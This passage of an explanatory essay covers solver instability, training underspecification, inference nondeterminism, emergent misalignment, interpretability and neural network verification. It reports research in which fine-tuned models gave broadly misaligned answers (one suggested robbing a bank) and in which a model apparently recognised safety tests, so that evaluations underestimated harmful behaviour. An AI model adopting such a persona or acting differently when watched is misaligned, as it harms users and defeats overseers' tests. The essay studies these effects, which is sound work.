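- **Circular rules**, which depend on each other's conclusions. A checker can draw an arrow from each rule to every rule that uses its conclusion, and then look for loops. Not every loop is an error, since the definition of a path contains one.

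A computer can easily compare 6,200 rules in pairs, which takes about 19 million comparisons. But finding faults that appear only when three rules combine means considering about 40 billion combinations, and many faults also depend on the order in which the rules run.

### When renaming a variable breaks a proof

The same loss of control affects some tools for proving programs correct. Many of these tools rely on an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which searches for values that make a formula true. To prove that a program has some property, the tool gives the solver a formula that is true when the property fails. If the solver shows that no values satisfy the formula, the property always holds. The search can be enormous, so solvers use rules of thumb to choose what to try next.

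In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how much these choices depend on irrelevant details. They took 17,043 queries from six verification projects and shuffled each query's statements, renamed its symbols, or gave the solver a different random seed, none of which changes the query's meaning. For each method, they tested 60 variants of each query, with a limit of 60 seconds per variant. They called a query unstable if the solver succeeded too rarely for the query to count as reliably solvable but too often for it to count as unsolvable.

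With the newest version of the solver Z3, 2.6% of the queries were unstable, and 5.0% were in the worst project. These may be underestimates, because the queries came from finished projects, whose developers had probably already repaired the most troublesome proofs. Raising the time limit to 150 seconds helped only a little. Zhou and colleagues also found 285 queries that were stable in one version of Z3 but unstable in a later one. They traced the instability of 115 of them to a single ten-line change that affected how Z3 ordered the parts of "or" statements.

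When a query is unstable, the solver normally times out or returns "unknown" rather than accepting a false proof. Engineers can therefore still trust a guarantee once they have it, as far as they trust the solver, but they can't predict whether the solver will prove it again after they rename a variable.

Instability seems to be worse for hard problems. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran Z3 and another solver, cvc5, on 60,000 shuffled queries. In one set, from a tool that searches models of programs for errors, Z3 was unstable on 8% of randomly chosen queries and 29% of queries chosen because at least one solver had timed out on them. In another set, Z3 was stable on all the randomly chosen queries, so instability also depends heavily on the kind of work.

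The choice of language can also affect stability. Two teams verified versions of the same security software, and one team used a restricted logic for which a complete decision method exists. On comparable parts, 0.52% of that version's queries were unstable, against 4.27% for the other. Zhou and colleagues caution that the versions also differed in other ways. Queries from Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust, also tend to be stable. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports that all 363 queries in one Verus project were stable in their original form, as were 99% of the 1,472 in another.

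### Are readable rules enough?

Matthias calls the lost flow of control "not a big problem" as long as people can read the rules and correct them. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, likewise call logic rules "easily comprehensible by humans". That is true of most single rules. A lift engineer who has never programmed can read the rule about smoke alarms and object to it. But she would also need to know which other rules compete with it, and she can't find that out by reading thousands of rules one at a time.

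*Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how far away the relevant rule can be. A developer had a proof that sometimes failed, and had already tried to stabilize it by giving it a separate query. The file contained six function definitions and imported 27 libraries with many more. The cause turned out to be an unrelated function in one of those libraries. The developer could inspect every definition, but nothing in the text pointed to that one. This fits the finding in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues) that irrelevant context accounts for 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries.

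Matthias's claim about correction is better supported. In 61% of the unstable queries that Zhou, Shah and colleagues studied, a single formula, often among thousands, caused the instability. Their tool compares successful and failed searches to find the formula responsible, then suggests a change, such as hiding a definition that the proof doesn't need. It repaired 70% of 615 unstable queries. General remedies have done less well. The researchers report that another team's method, which rewrites every query into a standard form, reduced instability by 20% in one project but raised it by 76% in another.

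Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues are more optimistic in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (2025), where they suspect that most instability comes from ordinary engineering faults. They examined 11 unstable queries by hand and found a fixable cause for each. Six were due to solver bugs, two to unsuitable settings, and three to wrong expectations about how the solver worked. Fixing the bugs cut the solver's time to under a second on three queries for which every variant had timed out at 60 seconds. The 11 queries are weak evidence about instability in general, because they are few and the team did not choose them systematically. The work also took a few months of training and several person-days per query, even though one member of the team was a developer of Z3.

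## What does training decide that the programmer does not?

A logic programmer gives up the order of the steps but still writes every rule. Someone who trains a neural network to control a lift writes no rules about lifts at all. Her main choices are these:

- The architecture is the network's formula. It fixes how many weights there are and how the network combines them with its inputs.
- The data are the training examples, each of which pairs an input with a desired output.
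- The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.
- The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. She also chooses its settings, such as the size of each adjustment.

A large network has billions of weights, and training sets their values. The programmer doesn't usually choose even the starting values individually, because a random number generator supplies them.

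### Gradient descent with two weights

Most optimisers are versions of gradient descent. For each weight *w*, the computer works out the slope of the loss *L*, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

*w* ← *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the step size, a small positive number. The computer repeats this step until the loss stops falling. The procedure uses no information about what a weight is for.

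Suppose a lift controller needs to know the number of passengers on board, *y*. A scale in the floor gives one estimate, *x*<sub>1</sub>, and a light beam at the door gives another, *x*<sub>2</sub>. A tiny network estimates *y* as *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and training sets the two weights. Both sensors worked perfectly while the engineers collected the data, so *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *y* are equal in every example. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore fit the data exactly.

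To keep the arithmetic short, take one example with *x*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> = *y* = 1 and let the loss be ½(*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup>. The slope is then *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> − 1 for both weights. With a step size of 0.1, two training runs from different starting points go like this:

| Step | Weights in run A | Weights in run B | Loss in both runs |
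|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | (1.1, −0.9) | 0.32 |
| 2 | (0.18, 0.18) | (1.18, −0.82) | 0.2048 |
| Limit | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0 |

Both weights always change by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. The loss is the same in both runs at every step, and the two trained networks give the same output whenever the sensors agree. When the beam fails with one passenger on board, the input is (1, 0), and network A outputs 0.5 while network B outputs 1.5.

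The programmer can do something about this if she thinks of it. Adding a training example with a broken beam, (1, 0) with the answer 1, forces the first weight to 1 and the second to 0. She could also add a penalty for large weights to the loss, which would bring both runs close to (0.5, 0.5). The networks would then agree with each other, but they would still output about half a passenger for (1, 0).

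### When the data leave the answer open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data that the optimiser never used. The usual check on a trained network is its score on held-out data, and both networks in the lift example would score perfectly.

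One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate *β* and the number of days *D* a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, and the first weeks of data are only enough to estimate this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, then *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 fits, and so does *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2. But the standard formula for the peak gives about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and about 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the starting value of *D* determined which forecast the model produced.

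They found the same thing in real data. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from people's genes, differing only in the choice among nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All did about equally well on British people, but their results varied far more on people from other backgrounds. The correlation between a predictor's scores on the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the one that did best on the British data would hardly have helped with the other group. They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Their accuracy on held-out images was almost identical, at about 75.9%. In every field the team examined, including medical imaging and language, networks with nearly equal scores behaved differently in tests of particular weaknesses.

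Underspecification differs from a fault in the data. D'Amour and colleagues also mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks did predict cancer in the training images, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same mistake, whereas with underspecification it may produce a different mistake or none. A programmer can store the seed and get exactly the same network again, but she still won't know whether the seed was a good one.

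### The same steps, but different answers

In a simple feedforward network, information flows only from input to output. The machine multiplies, adds and applies a simple function to the results, layer by layer, in the same order for every input. Most hand-written code runs less regularly because it has branches and interrupts. The programmer therefore regains much of the control over execution order that she gave up in logic programming, which counts against the idea that programmers have steadily lost control.

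With a trained network, the programmer can no longer tell what each step means. The hand-written controller had an instruction that switched the motor on if the door was shut, and the proof of rule D relied on it. A network has instructions such as "multiply the 312th number by −0.0471". Coverage, the share of a program that the tests have run, also becomes much less useful if it counts instructions, since a single test may run nearly all of them.

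A language model is a large network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It runs once for each token of its answer, giving every possible token a probability, and a small program then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

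A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should in theory make its output repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

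The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. The result therefore depends on the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

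A model's answer to the same prompt can vary with how busy the server is, because the server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes. Many engineers blamed the graphics chips that run these models, because the chips' many cores work in parallel and may finish in any order. But Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got the same result down to the last bit.

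The server was deterministic by the definition in the first section, since the same set of requests always gave the same results, but a single user couldn't see the whole input. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations to add in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. A programmer can regain this kind of control, as with the lock that restored the proof of rule D. It makes failures reproducible and so easier to trace, but it doesn't let anyone predict what the model will answer to a question that nobody has tried.

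### What developers can forecast before training

Developers can forecast the loss of a large language model far better than they can forecast particular behaviours. They train a series of small models, record the loss of each, and fit a curve called a scaling law. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>−*b*</sup> + *c*

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training, and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive constants. As *C* grows, the loss falls towards *c* and never goes below it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used a curve of this kind to predict the final loss of its model GPT-4 accurately, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of a programming test. Other abilities were harder to forecast. On one reasoning task, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

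The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, which is probably why it changes so smoothly. For the same reason, it is little help in predicting any one behaviour, especially a rare one. In the lift example, a perfect forecast of the loss would have been the same for both runs, although one network later output 0.5 and the other 1.5.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models trained to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect no one had forecast and now called emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned the models, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for ordinary computer code, each with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. They then asked the models eight open questions that had nothing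 to do with code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give the original results as about 20% misaligned answers for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. These answers ranged from misogyny to an intent to destroy humanity. The rate for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, was only 4.7%.

These rates are based on scores that a second language model gives each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

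Training on bad advice can cause broad misalignment, as training on insecure code does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on separate sets of bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and every set had the same effect. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Correct advice did not cause misalignment. Misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and in a model trained by reinforcement learning using only a score that rewarded wrong answers. When good and bad data were mixed, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

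These are artificial experiments, and language models wrote most of the bad advice. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned beforehand. The effect can also depend on technical choices that seem unrelated to morals. Drake and Eberstadt trained one Qwen model on the same insecure code in two ways. When they adjusted only a small set of added weights, a popular way to save computing power, 3.4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they adjusted all the weights. A programmer who picked the first method to save computing power would have no obvious reason to expect it to change the model's answers about humanity. Their work covers a single family of models, and they ran some of the experiments only once.

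Since then, researchers have had some success in predicting where the misalignment will show up. They use activations, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates while it processes an input. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations for the planned training prompts and for 822 test prompts before fine-tuning. They then measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more evil answers to the nearer prompts. Over 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance ordered the prompts perfectly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

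This is progress, but the correlation makes the method look more precise than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 similar prompts and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result, though they show that many other layers gave a similar pattern. A language model gave the scores, and its judgements had a correlation of only 0.60 with a person's. A developer can therefore use the method to rank groups of prompts, but not to predict what the model will say to a particular user. The developer also has to know what to look for. Before Betley's team discovered the effect, by accident according to Li and colleagues, nobody had a reason to measure how near a question about world politics lies to a set of programming exercises.

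### Is a neural network a black box?

A trainer can learn about the passenger counter by reading its weights, so Matthias's claim that testing is the only way is too strong in this case. Network B gives the light beam a weight of −0.5, so its estimate falls as the beam counts more people. Anyone who read the weights would spot this mistake at once, but no test with working sensors could reveal it. Interpretability research tries to make large networks readable in the same way, although a single weight in them means almost nothing on its own.

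Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list of "features". They looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad data, and narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly influenced misalignment. In ordinary text, the most influential of these was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models improved their answers, which shows that the feature is a cause of the behaviour.

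Their explanation is that the model had learned from its original training text to imitate villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that imitation because imitating a villain makes bad advice more probable, and the model also picks up the villain's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) support this with evidence from four open models. They searched a million web documents for the sources of the relevant features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

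Li and colleagues reject the persona account. They compared the directions in which activations shift in models misaligned by different data, and found almost no similarity between the direction for a model trained on bad medical advice and the one for a model trained on insecure code. When they removed the code model's direction from the medical model, the medical model became more misaligned. This is good evidence against a single "evil" direction that all such models share, but weaker evidence against personas in general, because Wang and colleagues had already found that different data activate different mixtures of features, with code's mixture unlike the others. The finding that an attempted remedy can increase misalignment matters more in practice. Drake and Eberstadt got a similarly unexpected result when they steered a model away from the persona direction while training it on bad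 medical advice, and the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

Features may be more useful as a warning. In the experiments with mixed data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the ordinary test still found no misaligned answers. A developer who saw this could stop and clean the data. The misaligned model was also easy to repair in this case. After 35 more training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned.

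A newer method reads activations as words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. For each layer *ℓ* they calculate

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub>

Here *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> are the activations at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and *h*<sub>final,t′</sub> are the last layer's activations at the same token or a later one. The average, taken over token positions in a thousand texts, captures how a small change in the middle of the network typically affects the model's output from that token on. Multiplying the actual activations by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and then applying the model's last step, which turns activations into word scores, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later.

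In one test, the researchers told the model to work out 3<sup>2</sup> − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. The list contained "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it, and "soccer" was high on the list just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the activations for "soccer" with those for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". *J-Space* (2026), a post on the website Hugging Face, notes that earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had already traced hidden reasoning steps and the planning of rhymes.

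During certain safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout, which suggests that the model had represented the situation as a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the corresponding activations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that the original test had not revealed, so a tester who watched only the output would have judged the model too favourably.

The new methods reveal much more than watching outputs does, but they help much less with seeing what is missing from a network, the limitation that worried Matthias more. This readout never captures more than 10% of the variation in the activations. It also handles only single-token concepts, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. In one experiment, the model had to continue a passage in which the next word should be an adjective. It used that information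 to continue correctly, but "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readout until the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. So an engineer who doesn't find "door" in the readout of a lift controller can't conclude that the network ignores the doors.

The search for unknown faults has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues started with a behaviour that Betley's team had already described, and with questions known to provoke it. When they repeated the first stage of their search with only the fine-tuning data in place of those questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 features that had increased most. But they needed a test for the harm to find out which of the 100 caused it, and they don't know how well the method would work without such a test.

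## How can a neural network be tested or proved safe?

Interpretability research can't yet show that a network has no hidden faults, so engineers who want that assurance still depend on testing and proof. Both methods were developed for hand-written programs and are hard to apply to a network, which has no readable instructions and usually no written specification.

### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

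A tester can find some faults in a network without an oracle. Suppose nobody recorded how many people were on board when testing the two passenger counters, network A (weights of 0.5 for both the scale and the light beam) and network B (1.5 for the scale and −0.5 for the beam). The tester can still use a metamorphic test that checks that the estimate does not fall when the beam counts one more person and the scale reading stays the same. When the (scale, beam) readings change from (1, 1) to (1, 2), network A's estimate rises from 1 to 1.5, but network B's drops from 1 to 0.5, so network B fails.

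But the tester has to pick the right relation. If she raises both readings by one and requires the estimate to rise by one, both networks pass the test.

Testers do the same with images. For example, they can add fog to a photograph of a road and require a driving network to steer much as before. Such relations hold only within limits that a person has to set. For instance, rotating a handwritten 6 slightly leaves it a 6, but rotating it by half a turn makes it a 9.

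Another substitute for an oracle is to look for disagreements among several networks trained for the same task, as Csmith did with C compilers. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a tool that searches for inputs on which the networks disagree. This method works less well for networks than for compilers, because networks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake.

### Does neuron coverage find faults?

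*DeepXplore* also introduced neuron coverage, because a single test may run nearly all of a network's instructions. A neuron is a unit that adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares it to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run.

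*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of the neurons, and adds that networks can still misbehave in unusual cases after full coverage. High coverage had looked harder to achieve at first, when a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The figures probably differ so much because coverage depends on the network and on the threshold, which the tester chooses. The passenger counter has a single neuron, so one test with working sensors covers it completely, and network B passes that test.

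Researchers then tried finer measures. One, described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides the range of each neuron's outputs during training into *k* sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, using six combinations of network and data and five sizes of test set. It concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reached a similar conclusion about robustness, a network's ability to keep its answer when the input changes slightly.

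Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted that the existing measures were poor and proposed a new one, Neural Coverage. For a single neuron, it is the variance of the outputs across all tests. For a layer, it also includes how the neurons' outputs vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

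Yuan and colleagues suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. It stays at 100 if the tester runs +10 and −10 first, but ends at 62.5 if she runs +5 and −5 first. In experiments with real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order could reduce the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues still think it could help tools that generate varied tests.

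Coverage is a clear measure for a hand-written program, because a test can't expose a fault in a line it never runs. In a network, most neurons contribute to most answers, and a fault lies in how their values combine. Low neuron coverage may mean that the tests are too alike, but high coverage is weak evidence of safety.

### Adversarial examples

Ordinary test data can also miss faults that an attacker finds easily. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify an image. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

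A common way to find one uses the same slopes as training. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input *x* to raise the loss:

*x* ← *x* + *η* × sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

Here "sign" means that every number in the image moves by the same small amount *η*, in whichever direction raises the loss. If a step takes a number more than *ε* from its original value, the attacker moves it back to that limit before taking the next step.

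Many small changes can add up to a large effect. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, and a network multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the attacker raises every number that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 3% of the range, and lowers the others by the same amount, the total rises by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or almost 1.

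Developers can make networks more robust by including adversarial examples in training, or by training them so that robustness is easier to prove. Robustness remains an unsolved problem even for small images. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe six classifiers trained with recent methods for provable robustness. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of images for which the network's answer is correct and a tool has proved that no permitted change to the image alters it.

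| Images | Largest change to each number | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks correctly classify well over 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so the developer gives up a lot of accuracy to get these guarantees. In the middle row, the tool ran out of time on only 1.3% of the images, so for roughly a fifth of all images, the network classified the original correctly but misclassified a version with a permitted change.

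Attackers do something similar to language models when they search for a jailbreak, a wording that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. The permitted changes are much harder to define here, because two sentences can make the same request with almost no words in common.

### What evaluations of language models can show

A behavioural evaluation runs a language model on prepared questions or simulated tasks and scores the results. One bad answer proves that the model can give bad answers, but a run without any is much weaker evidence that it is safe. Even with a large enough sample, the result covers only questions like those in the evaluation. For example, a tester who had asked the models in Betley's experiment only for code would have found security holes but had no reason to suspect broad misalignment.

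Test results are harder to interpret if a model can detect that it is being tested. Hand-written software can do this too. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Programmers had written that behaviour into the software, so investigators could look for the instructions responsible. But a trained model may behave differently in tests without its developer knowing.

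Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the tester will measure

(1 − 0.9) × 1% = 0.1%

and underestimate the danger tenfold. Running a million more tests of the same kind would make the figure of 0.1% more precise, but it would still be wrong.

Gurnee and colleagues uncovered harmful behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by removing activations, which suggests that models recognising tests is a practical problem. Their method doesn't give the true rate of harmful behaviour either, because removing activations may disturb the model in other ways. Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise, for example by basing them on real conversations, but they then need a way to check that the model hasn't recognised them.

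### Proving a property of a small network

A proof avoids the problem of choosing tests, because it covers every permitted input. Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Consider a network with two such units:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

The input *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that *y* is at most 1.5.

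The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(−*x*), so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This leaves the property undecided, because 2 is more than 1.5. The upper bound is too high because the method bounds each unit separately, and the two units can't both be 1, since *x* can't be positive and negative at once.

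The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem at zero, which is called branching:

- If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives −*x*, so *y* is between 0 and 1.
- If *x* is between 0 and 1, the first unit gives *x* and the second gives 0, so *y* is again between 0 and 1.

In both cases *y* is at most 1, which proves the property.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never exceeds the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never exceeds (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, *x* cancels out, which shows that ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) is at most 1. Most of the leading tools carry linear bounds like these through the network and split only where the bounds are too loose.

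### Why large networks are hard to verify

A ReLU unit is undecided if its input could be positive or negative. With *k* undecided units, there are up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> cases to check, so a network with 300 units could have about 10<sup>90</sup> cases. A good tool usually checks far fewer because it uses bounds to settle many units at once, but nobody can guarantee this for every network.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The unit ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) gives 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. A network can add up one such unit for each condition, plus units that detect inputs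 other than 0 and 1. A tool that always quickly determined whether the total can be 0 would solve every puzzle of this type quickly. VNN-COMP includes 100 such puzzles with known answers to check the tools.

In principle, though, a ReLU network is easier to verify than a program in general. It has finitely many cases, each involving only linear formulas, so a tool that calculates exactly will always reach an answer with enough time. Rice's theorem rules out any such method for arbitrary programs. The network has this advantage because it contains no loops that might run forever. In practice, the hand-written lift controller is still much easier to verify, because nobody can arrange a trained network's weights as neatly as the controller's programmer arranged the instructions for doors and motors.

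### What the tools can prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 tasks in its main track.

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, solving 3,164 tasks (93.8%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also won the previous year's competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, Vibecheck came second with 92.1% and PyRAT third with 79.4%. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a tool in which a language model writes the software. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck in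 the main track.

The overall percentage depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Almost a third came from one set about tiny sentence classifiers. The results of α,β-CROWN on individual sets are more informative:

| Task | Weights per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
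| Image classification with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification with VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and recommend a turn. When researchers first checked properties of these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes per check.

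A vision transformer processes images with the kind of architecture that language models use. The ones in the competition are far smaller than practical ones and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Their developers reduced the number of layers and replaced one component to make verification easier. Even so, α,β-CROWN couldn't prove or disprove 77 of the 200 properties.

The result for VGGNet-16 shows that a tool can handle a large network if the property is narrow enough. Each of the network's 18 properties concerns small changes to the pixels of one photograph, and some involve only one pixel. The three traffic sign networks are much smaller, and two of them classify about 95% or more of German signs correctly, but no tool proved any robustness property for any of the three.

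### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect answer from eight of the 13 tools in the main track. They also counted missing counterexamples as incorrect. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, which its developer blames mainly on a late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the winner had one.

More errors may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers normally cannot detect a false proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. One set of 60 tasks therefore contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and PyRAT found 7. The vision transformer results should also be treated with caution. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 properties, far more than the overall winner, but the creators of that set had removed most cases with known adversarial examples, so the set is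 poor at exposing false proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

Rounding makes even a counterexample hard to judge. Proof methods usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount. In the two-unit network above, *y* is at most 1 whenever *x* lies between −1 and 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit *x* = 1.0001, which gives *y* = 1.0001, and the judges would have to accept both a proof of the property and a counterexample to it.

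Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software. If the output breaks the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. The organisers admit this is a compromise, because their own run also rounds numbers.

Anyone who uses a verified network faces the same gap. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not cover the network as it runs on a particular chip, because the order in which the chip adds numbers can affect the result. Thinking Machines found that a different order could change a language model's answer. The gap matters only when an output is very close to the limit, and an engineer can allow for it by proving a slightly stricter property than she needs.

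### Attempts on language models

Language models are much harder to verify, because they are larger and multiply activations together as well as adding them. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions verification tools for recurrent networks, which process text token by token, and a tool called DeepT for transformers.

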